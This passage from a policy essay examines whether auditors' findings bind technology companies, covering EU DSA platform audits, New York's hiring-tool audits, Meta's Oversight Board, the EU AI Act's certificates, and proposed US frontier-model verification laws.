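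KPMG's percentages for single obligations add up to 100 without these missing opinions, so withheld opinions are not counted. The effect is clearest at X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry guidance and gave X negative opinions on several duties, including two central to the rules on systemic risk. X then hired BDO, which followed the guidance. In 2025 X had no negative opinions on any single obligation, although BDO gave it a negative opinion overall because so many investigations were open.

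The set of services also changed, since four had their first audit in 2025, and auditors grade differently. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion to having the highest share of negative opinions. Part of that increase may come from how the opinions were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

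A positive opinion may not mean much either. Albert found that first-round auditors largely checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing its risks, not whether the assessment was any good. For example, the law requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when to do this, but none of the three named a feature that should have been assessed and wasn't. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises the auditors' reluctance to interpret the law. A platform can follow such advice by adding a paragraph to its internal rules, so a high rate of compliance is less impressive.

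### Which advice the platforms take

Google's reply to its 2025 audit is a good example of the system working. EY examined 352 obligations across the five services and gave 21 negative opinions. Google reported that it had fixed the problems behind 18 of them. It fixed eleven during the audit, including nine from the previous year's findings, and EY checked all eleven. Google says it fixed the other seven afterwards, but those fixes won't be independently checked until the next audit.

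Many of the faults were small. One Google Shopping policy had no summary for users. At YouTube, 24 of 33 sets of terms were missing in at least one of the EU's 24 official languages. Within weeks, YouTube translated the set with the most missing languages. It promised to assess the other 23 and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". A count of accepted recommendations would probably include that promise, though YouTube could keep it without translating anything.

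Meta also followed the easier advice. After its first audit, Meta (2024) reported that it had dealt with two findings, about missing explanations in its library of advertisements and a missing option in Facebook Dating. It was still working on three others, all about details missing from a transparency report.

X was much less willing. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), it accepted some modest changes, such as repairing a link to a contact form, deleting the word "might" from its explanation of why a user is seeing an advertisement, and keeping fuller minutes of board discussions. It declined at least ten other recommendations. For five of these it gave almost word for word the same explanation, that the Commission was investigating the matter and its decision might conflict with the auditor's view, so X would wait. Those five covered nearly everything FTI had recommended on systemic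 risk, including a full risk assessment of each recommender system.

X gave a more specific answer on checking users' ages. FTI wanted strong age verification and pointed to a technical standard. X replied that the standard allowed companies to collect extra personal data, while the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect more data to find out whether a user is a child. It also noted that the Commission was preparing guidelines. A duty to explain should produce reasons like these, whether or not X was right, because another expert can examine them and point out any errors.

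Nobody has to assess a platform's reasons for not following an auditor's recommendations. In X's second audit report (X, 2025), BDO stated that it had not examined X's implementation report. The Commission may read a platform's reasons, but the DSA sets no date by which it must accept or reject them.

A company can therefore repeat the same refusal every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again declined to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but it has no further step to take.

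In all these examples, the platforms tended to accept advice that was cheap and precise and to refuse advice that would have changed the product. Cost may not be the only reason, because the duties on systemic risk are also the vaguest in the law, which gives platforms more room to disagree in good faith about what they require. But X also refused some quite specific requests, and a later fine covered the issue raised in one of them.

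### What the Commission did with the findings

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches concerned X's public advertisement repository, which the law requires so that outsiders can see who is advertising what to whom. In August 2024, FTI had pointed out that users could search only one EU country at a time and advised X to allow searches across several. X declined because of the investigation. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the one-country limit was among the defects the Commission relied on.

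The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, a month before FTI finished its audit. These dates don't support the idea that X was penalized for ignoring the audit. According to Fabbri, the Commission based its case on X's answers to its questions, independent studies, interviews with experts and its own tests of the product.

FTI had also been more lenient than the Commission. Although it criticised the search tool, it graded the obligation "positive with comments", which meant that X had complied in all material respects. The Commission found that X had artificially made each search take 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even when there were no results. In a study it cited, only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users were found in the repository. The contents list of the European Commission's *Commission Decision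 of 5.12.2025* (2025) shows that X raised the independent audit's conclusions in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach.

If the auditor's opinion had bound the Commission as well as X, the opinion would have cleared the repository. If only the auditor's recommendations had been binding, X would have had to improve the search tool more than a year earlier. It could apparently still have kept the delay, which FTI's finding, as X reproduced it, did not mention.

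The Commission has since imposed two larger fines: €200 million on the marketplace Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on AliExpress in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Audits seem to have played little part in either. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal goods, and KPMG, the company's first auditor, had withheld an opinion on those duties.

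Other enforcement deals with the same problems as the audits but has no visible link to them. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Commission accepted Meta's promise to provide easily accessible complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram. Auditors across the industry had found many faults in how platforms handle complaints. Albert allows that audits add to the background against which the Commission judges a platform. The Commission may well have read the auditors' reports, but it has not publicly credited an audit with starting a case.

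Investigations have affected audits more clearly than audits have affected investigations. In the 2026 round, which is not yet complete, KPMG said it could not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte left seven matters out of its audit of the online retailer Shein for the same reason. The auditor therefore reaches no conclusion on the very duties that a regulator already suspects the platform of breaching, and the platform has no findings on them to answer. Albert points out that this could last for years if auditors also wait for appeals to finish.

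Changing auditors does not always get a platform a more lenient one. AliExpress and X were the only two of the first nineteen services to change auditors for the second round. AliExpress's new auditor, FTI, wrote in its 2026 report that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products worked well enough. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as very low.

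### New York's audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated employment decision tools, which score or screen job applicants, but does not require employers to respond to the findings. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Cen and Alur give the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation.

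The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to the next stage, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

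Local Law 144 does not adopt that threshold or any other. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the tool without changing anything or giving a reason. But a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence of discrimination under other laws, which gives an employer with a bad result a motive not to publish.

Few employers seem to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for them as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

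The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, which the city's rules define narrowly. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets the definition, and it does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that the tool doesn't. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, uses one that it considers outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The same discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since an employer that dislikes its result can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing.

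In principle, a regulator could have asked employers the questions that the students could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones that it had missed. The two public bodies thus reached very different results for the same companies. Because the 17 cases are only possible violations in a small group, they don't show how common violations are across the city.

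According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks. The department found violations especially hard to identify when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints don't help much in such cases, because applicants who have not been told about a tool have little reason to complain about it. The Comptroller made 13 advisory recommendations to the department, and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them.

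In the EU, by contrast, 23 of the 25 services that the DSA required to undergo an audit had published a report by December 2025. Much of this difference is probably because the Commission names the platforms that the audit rule covers, which makes a missing report easy to notice. Nobody has a list of the employers in New York that should have published. Any law that obliges AI developers to answer their auditors would need a similar list, or a test that outsiders can apply themselves, such as one based on training compute.

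### Meta's rulings and recommendations

Binding and advisory decisions can be compared more directly at Meta's Oversight Board, because the same people issue both. Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the Board published its first rulings in January 2021. If the Board rules that a post must be removed or restored, Meta has promised to comply within seven days unless that would break the law. If the Board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply publicly, normally within 60 days. Meta took on both duties voluntarily, and no statute makes even the rulings binding.

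A case from Cambodia shows the difference between binding rulings and advice. In June 2023 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta took the video down, as the ruling required, but two months later it declined to suspend the accounts, saying that this would not be consistent with its policies.

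Neither Meta nor the Board has reported a ruling that Meta refused to carry out, which puts compliance with rulings at or near 100%. By the Board's own count, around the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations.

The meaning of that three-quarters figure depends on what counts as implementing a recommendation. For example, in December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations about Meta's "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. Meta said the following March that it would carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, continue assessing one, and take no further action on five. Meta therefore accepted 81% of the recommendations if partial acceptance counts and 34% if it doesn't.

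Meta and the Board also count different things. Meta's replies state what it intends to do, so a company could improve its rate on that measure by making more promises. The Board tracks what happens afterwards and looks for published evidence. It has a separate category for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out, or was already following, without publishing anything to prove it.

Even with agreed definitions, the difference in how often Meta follows rulings and recommendations would not measure the effect of making a decision binding. A ruling usually concerns a single post, which Meta can delete or restore in minutes at almost no cost. A recommendation may require new software, more moderators who speak a particular language, or changes to how Meta treats politicians and celebrities with large audiences. Meta would probably follow most rulings about single posts even if they were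 only advice. The Board also knows that Meta can refuse recommendations, and may put its more ambitious ideas in them.

The Board required more of Facebook in one ruling. In May 2021 it upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the suspension had no end date, and gave Facebook six months to decide on a proportionate penalty. Within a month, Facebook announced a two-year suspension and said it would fully implement 15 of the 19 recommendations that came with the ruling. Facebook therefore complied with the binding part of the decision on a politically important matter, although it chose the length of the penalty itself.

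Recommendations are also easier to undo. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the Board said Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure, and made further recommendations. The Board had no power to keep the earlier policies in place while Meta responded.

Meta's record on rulings is a poor guide to how an AI company would treat an order to postpone a launch, because a delay could be very expensive. Its response to recommendations may be a better guide to how a developer would treat an auditor's advice, because both involve changes of a similar size. If so, a developer would accept much of the advice, often with amendments, and remain free to refuse the rest.

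### When the reply comes too late

Timing is the biggest obstacle to using the DSA's version of comply or explain for AI models. DSA audits cover the past year of a service that is already running, so waiting a month for an answer usually does little harm. If an adverse finding came a week before a launch, a developer with a month to reply could release the model on schedule and send its reasons three weeks later. The duty would have to require an answer before release to affect that decision.

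An early answer would be useful even if the developer refused the advice, because someone senior would have to sign a statement that the company knew about the fault and was going ahead. A court or regulator could later hold the company to that statement. That might be enough to make the company rebuild a filter if the work took two days. But if the repair meant missing a launch date that competitors were watching, the behaviour of X and Pornhub suggests that the company would explain its refusal instead of making the repair.

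Someone also has to judge a company's explanation for refusing a recommendation. When X refused five sets of recommendations because an investigation was open, no authority had to decide whether waiting was acceptable. A rule could give the regulator a short period to reject a company's reasons, and the recommendation would become an order if it did. A rule could also bar companies from citing an open investigation unless the regulator agreed. Either rule would leave the company less choice, and the regulator would need enough expert staff to answer within days.

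The Commission has now made audit advice binding on X in one area. In July 2026 it accepted the company's plan for repairing its advertising repository and its treatment of researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. If the auditor makes recommendations, X must carry them out in full. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the plan's audit measures insufficient, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. X now has a stronger reason to care who the auditor is.

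## How laws turn an auditor's finding into a binding decision

The plan that makes audit advice binding on X covers only one company, which had already broken the law. A general law must specify in advance who can turn a finding into an obligation, and on what grounds. The EU's AI Act lets a private certifier keep certain products off the market by its own decision. American proposals for the most capable models mostly have the auditor report to an official or a court that decides whether to act.

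### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI mostly according to what people use it for. The uses it classes as high-risk include screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying people by their faces. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Before a company sells a high-risk system, it must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 determines who checks that the system meets them.

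For hiring, credit and most of the other listed uses, the company checks its own system and no outside body takes part. A company may check its own biometric system, meaning one used for remote identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by sensitive traits, only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, or to a public authority if police or immigration authorities will use the system. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure the law already prescribes for that product, which for many medical devices also means a notified body. A large language model needs no certificate of its own, because the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

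Where a biometric system needs a certificate, the process runs like this:

1. The company applies to a notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. It hands over its technical documentation and gives access to the data it used for training and testing.
2. The notified body examines the material and, if the company's tests do not satisfy it, runs its own. It then grants the certificate or refuses it with reasons. If the training data were at fault, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
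3. With a certificate, the company may sell the system. The certificate lasts up to four years and can be extended. A substantial modification sends the company back to the first step.
4. If the system later stops meeting the requirements, Article 44 obliges the notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline that the body sets.

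A notified body can refuse a certificate without any official's approval. The Act forbids selling the system without the certificate, and national authorities enforce that ban with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The notified body itself cannot fine anyone or seize a product. After a refusal, a company can repair the system and reapply, or it can appeal. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure but does not specify who hears the appeal or how long it may take. Article 46 lets a national authority temporarily allow an uncertified system onto the market for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

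The Act can leave this decision to a private body partly because it sets the requirements itself. The notified body decides only whether a system meets those written requirements, not whether the product is worth having. The requirements are loosely worded. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The harmonised standards are supposed to make such words precise.

No one knows how often notified bodies will refuse certification, because the rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

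### Alerts about general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the Act relies on the Commission's AI Office, advised by a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

The Commission may then use its powers, but Article 90 does not oblige it to. The Commission can demand documents from the developer under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, up to withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

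An alert therefore resembles the referrals described earlier, with several discretionary steps between the experts' suspicion and any duty on the developer. If the panel learned of a jailbreak a week before a launch, the Commission would have to complete these steps very fast to affect the release. General-purpose models get a weaker procedure than biometric products, even though they could do the most damage. This is probably because there is no agreed test that a general-purpose model passes or fails, so a certifier would have nothing definite to certify.

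### An ordinary finding under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal tries to work without such a test. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would require the largest developers to hire one. This requirement would apply to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

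The IVO judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An IVO must therefore assess the benefits as well as the risks, which goes well beyond what a notified body does.

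The IVO reports at least every six months. If it finds the mitigation inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, the bill sets this timetable:

| Days after the developer receives the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its findings and recommended fixes to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the fixes |
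| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the department a report that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

If the developer rejects the main fix and the IVO's opinion is that the rest is inadequate, nothing follows automatically. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it fails to respond, misrepresents the position in its report to the department, or refuses the IVO access, but the bill contains no penalty for declining a recommended fix. Section 5 uses the phrase "corrective action obligations" once, though no clause there plainly creates such an obligation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text does not mention one either.

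This is close to the DSA's comply-or-explain duty, except that the IVO must say within a week whether the developer's answer is good enough, and an official receives the verdict. The department can also order a further assessment to check whether the developer made the fixes. If a developer kept refusing, there would be a dated and signed record of its refusals that included another organization's opinion.

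The Commerce Department's rules could still give an ordinary finding more force. The department would have 180 days to write rules for the scheme, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If that phrase refers to developers, the department could make some fixes compulsory. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, so it may only concern what an IVO must do to keep its licence. Even if it covers developers, the bill does not list failure to take corrective action as a punishable violation, so a court might have to decide what legal effect such a rule would have.

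The other way is through the developer's own safety policy. Section 4 requires developers above a lower size threshold to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. A separate auditor checks compliance every year. If that auditor finds that a company skipped a test its framework required, the Attorney General can sue for an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million a day. But a finding that the company's safeguards are too weak may have no legal consequence.

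That gives developers a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier safety law, and keeps a separate policy. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would limit how little developers could promise in the legal version, but those requirements do not exist yet.

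The bill grew out of a discussion draft that seems to have gone further, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped develop the IVO idea, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that under the draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product if a verifier found it too dangerous to release. In the July bill, attorneys general can seek injunctions to enforce the duties in the IVO section, but an IVO's conclusion that a product is too dangerous is not itself a violation.

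Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted IVOs, welcomed the bill but asked for this gap to be closed. It wanted the government to have tools to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### The 72-hour referral

However, if an IVO determines that a model's inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The developer cannot prevent the referral.

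The bill sends the referral to the Secretary "for consideration of an emergency order", but does not require the Secretary to issue one, answer the IVO or decide by a particular date. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary responsible for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. An order can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, in whole or in part. It binds the developer as soon as it is delivered, but even a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years.

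In the opening case, launch is a week away. If the IVO thinks the weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary should hear of it at least four days before launch and could stop the launch with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. If the IVO thinks the safeguards are merely inadequate, the developer's first answer isn't due until a week after launch.

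The number of findings an IVO must refer therefore depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today poses an imminent one, even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. An IVO that read the definition this way would have to refer many more findings than one that used the everyday sense of "imminent", which might refer almost none because a tester who has found a jailbreak rarely knows of anyone about to use it. The sponsors presumably meant something closer to the everyday sense, since they called the resulting orders "emergency orders".

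The Secretary can also act without a referral, so a lenient IVO cannot shield its client from the government. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials wanted to repeat the June directive against Fable 5 on that ground, they could not use export controls, and the Secretary would have to describe the risk and the conditions for lifting the order.

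None of this is law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party and showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not yet been released, so the rules on referral could also change.

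A bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). With a Republican president, though, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Senators have been working on a separate draft. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft's negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models.

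### What Anthropic has proposed

Developers have published their own plans, which differ most on whether anyone can stop a release. OpenAI's plan does not let the evaluator block deployment, while Anthropic's, published eight days later, lets the government do so. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) drew this contrast in its commentary on OpenAI's plan.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is really a menu. Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and engage at least one independent evaluator to review them. Anthropic then offers several ways for a government agency to act on what the evaluator finds. It lists four violations that could justify a sanction:

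- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer or ban it from releasing further models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

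Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power. The law could require the agency to sue, so that a court imposes the remedy, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. Another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

Under this last option, an evaluator's favourable finding can bind the government, even though an adverse finding does not bind the developer, because the agency still has to decide whether to pursue it. If the developer and its evaluator both conclude that the risk is low, an agency whose own experts disagree has no violation to rely on. It could only argue that the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, which would be a weak argument if a competent evaluator with good access had simply made a mistake.

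Timing is also a problem, because the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed" and so may not cover a model that is a week from release. An agency could ban that launch because of an uncorrected violation involving an earlier model, but for a first offence it might have to wait until the dangerous model was released. The wording may simply be imprecise, since Anthropic says these options are meant to block or deter the deployment of unsafe models.

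In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. The options listed in June had included court enforcement, but they also covered significant risks that were not imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

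Amodei goes further in his November essay, which lists five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast companies may use new models to build better ones. Government bodies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block a model's training as well as its release if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

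| | June framework | October bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The developer and an independent evaluator, possibly licensed | Evaluators who need no licence | Government bodies or licensed third parties |
| What justifies a block | One of four listed violations | An imminent catastrophic risk | Capabilities beyond set limits without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if the agency must sue | A court | The government |
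| What they can stop | Further releases and, in extreme cases, models in use | A model | Training and release |

Anthropic's position thus moved in both directions within six months. The documents also differed in purpose, since the June framework set out choices for legislators, the October text was a draft for negotiation, and the November essay states principles. The essay's threshold would be the easiest for an auditor to apply, if someone could put it into words. A test can show that capabilities have passed a limit and an audit can show that safeguards have not improved, so no one would have to predict a catastrophe.

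Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports objections that even this would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Mowshowitz objected that the big developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring testing would change little unless it gave the results "teeth", and wanted Anthropic to explain how it would do that.

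### Private regulators with their own penalties

Every American proposal so far leaves the binding decision to an official or a judge. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a bolder proposal. It starts from the premise that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies accountable to nobody.

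In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes its own detailed rules, monitors the developer and penalises violations. Government officials supervise the regulators instead of the developers, and can revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients fail to meet the required outcomes.

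This design turns a finding into an obligation much sooner, because the organization that discovers the weak safeguards can itself require a repair, without having to persuade a Secretary of Commerce who has never seen the model. Competition is meant to reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes, but it could just as well reward those that require the least, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator has become too lenient. When the risk is catastrophic, the clearest sign of leniency would be the catastrophe itself, which makes relying on the government to notice a serious difficulty.

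The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this structure. It has competing licensed bodies and a public standard, and the government can revoke a licence if a verifier's work proves inadequate. It omits the private body's power to penalise, although a trace remains in the licensing rules, which require an applicant to describe its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. Later sections mention only recommending it. In the Washington Examiner, Hadfield argues for the bill mainly on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet and that a market of paid verifiers would attract the money and talent to build them. The argument relies less on the force of a verifier's verdict.

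California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are milder still, because their private audits are voluntary and may reduce a developer's liability. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state certify developers that applied. A developer without a certificate could still sell its models, but would not have the defence that certification provided in injury lawsuits. If the certifier withdrew its approval, the developer would lose only that defence.

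A voluntary certificate of this kind influences mainly the companies that want it. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to apply, and one confident in its lawyers could ignore an adverse finding. Governor Gavin Newsom's working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025, favoured independent assessment of developers' safety claims and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. But it, too, did not propose making audits binding or letting an assessor stop a release.

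### Who should have the last word

The FRONTIER Act's standard is a good reason to leave the final decision with government. Someone has to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, for example by comparing faster drug discovery with a small probability of many deaths. Auditors who are skilled at finding jailbreaks are not thereby qualified to make that comparison for the public. Officials are at least answerable to elected politicians, and they may have intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model.

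The auditor's independence is also doubtful when the developer hires it, as it would under the bill. Anthropic's June framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

American constitutional law also limits the power that private bodies can hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners fix wages and hours for others. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the company remained subordinate to a federal agency. A private AI regulator would be open to challenge if it could impose penalties on its own authority, but would be more likely to survive one if an agency could review and reverse its orders. The law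 therefore does not rule out all of Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

One argument for relying on an auditor is that officials may not explain their decisions. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Hadfield noted that, by Anthropic's account, the government had shown almost none of its evidence in the Fable 5 dispute. An auditor that must publish its methods and apply the same ones to every client is easier to hold to account on the facts than an official who doesn't have to explain a decision.

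Officials can also fail by doing nothing. A Secretary of Commerce is responsible for promoting American industry, and InfoCom reports that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI. An IVO could make a correct referral within 72 hours and get no response. The bill requires the Secretary to inform Congress of every order issued, but not of referrals the Secretary decides to ignore. Requiring the Secretary to report those too would add little work and would leave the decision with the Secretary.

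These arguments are partly about different decisions. An auditor is likely to know more than anyone in government about factual questions, such as whether testers defeated a safeguard or whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Whether society should accept the remaining risk is a political judgement, and an auditor who made the final decision without a standard set by the legislature would be making policy. A legislature can give the auditor more to decide by settling some of the political question in advance, as the EU did for biometric systems and as Amodei's proposed limits might do for frontier models.

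A law can also let an auditor block a product without making the auditor's approval binding. An EU notified body can keep a biometric system off the market, but its certificate does not bind the authorities, since Article 82 lets them act against a system that meets every requirement and still presents a risk. Under Anthropic's "cabined" option, a mistaken favourable evaluation could leave the agency unable to act. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the EU's arrangement is safer because an auditor that favours its client can do less harm.

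## Whether a sanction applies at once or waits for review

A law that settles who makes the final decision must also settle whether a sanction takes effect at once or is stayed during a review of that decision. The choice matters even if the final ruling is the same in both cases, because a model may sell for only a year or so before a better one replaces it, and a review can take half that time.

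### A review that takes 26 weeks

Suppose a newly released model earns its developer 20 units of money a week. An authority accepts an auditor's finding that the safeguards are inadequate and orders the developer to withdraw the model. The developer asks for a review, which takes 26 weeks. If it keeps selling the model during the review and loses, it pays a fine of 300 units. Everyone puts the probability that the reviewer will uphold the order at 0.8.

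If the law stays the order, the developer can earn 26 × 20 = 520 by carrying on. Its expected fine is 0.8 × 300 = 240, so carrying on leaves it 280 better off than stopping. Stronger evidence from the auditor wouldn't make stopping the more profitable choice, because a developer that was certain to lose would still earn 520, pay 300 and keep 220.

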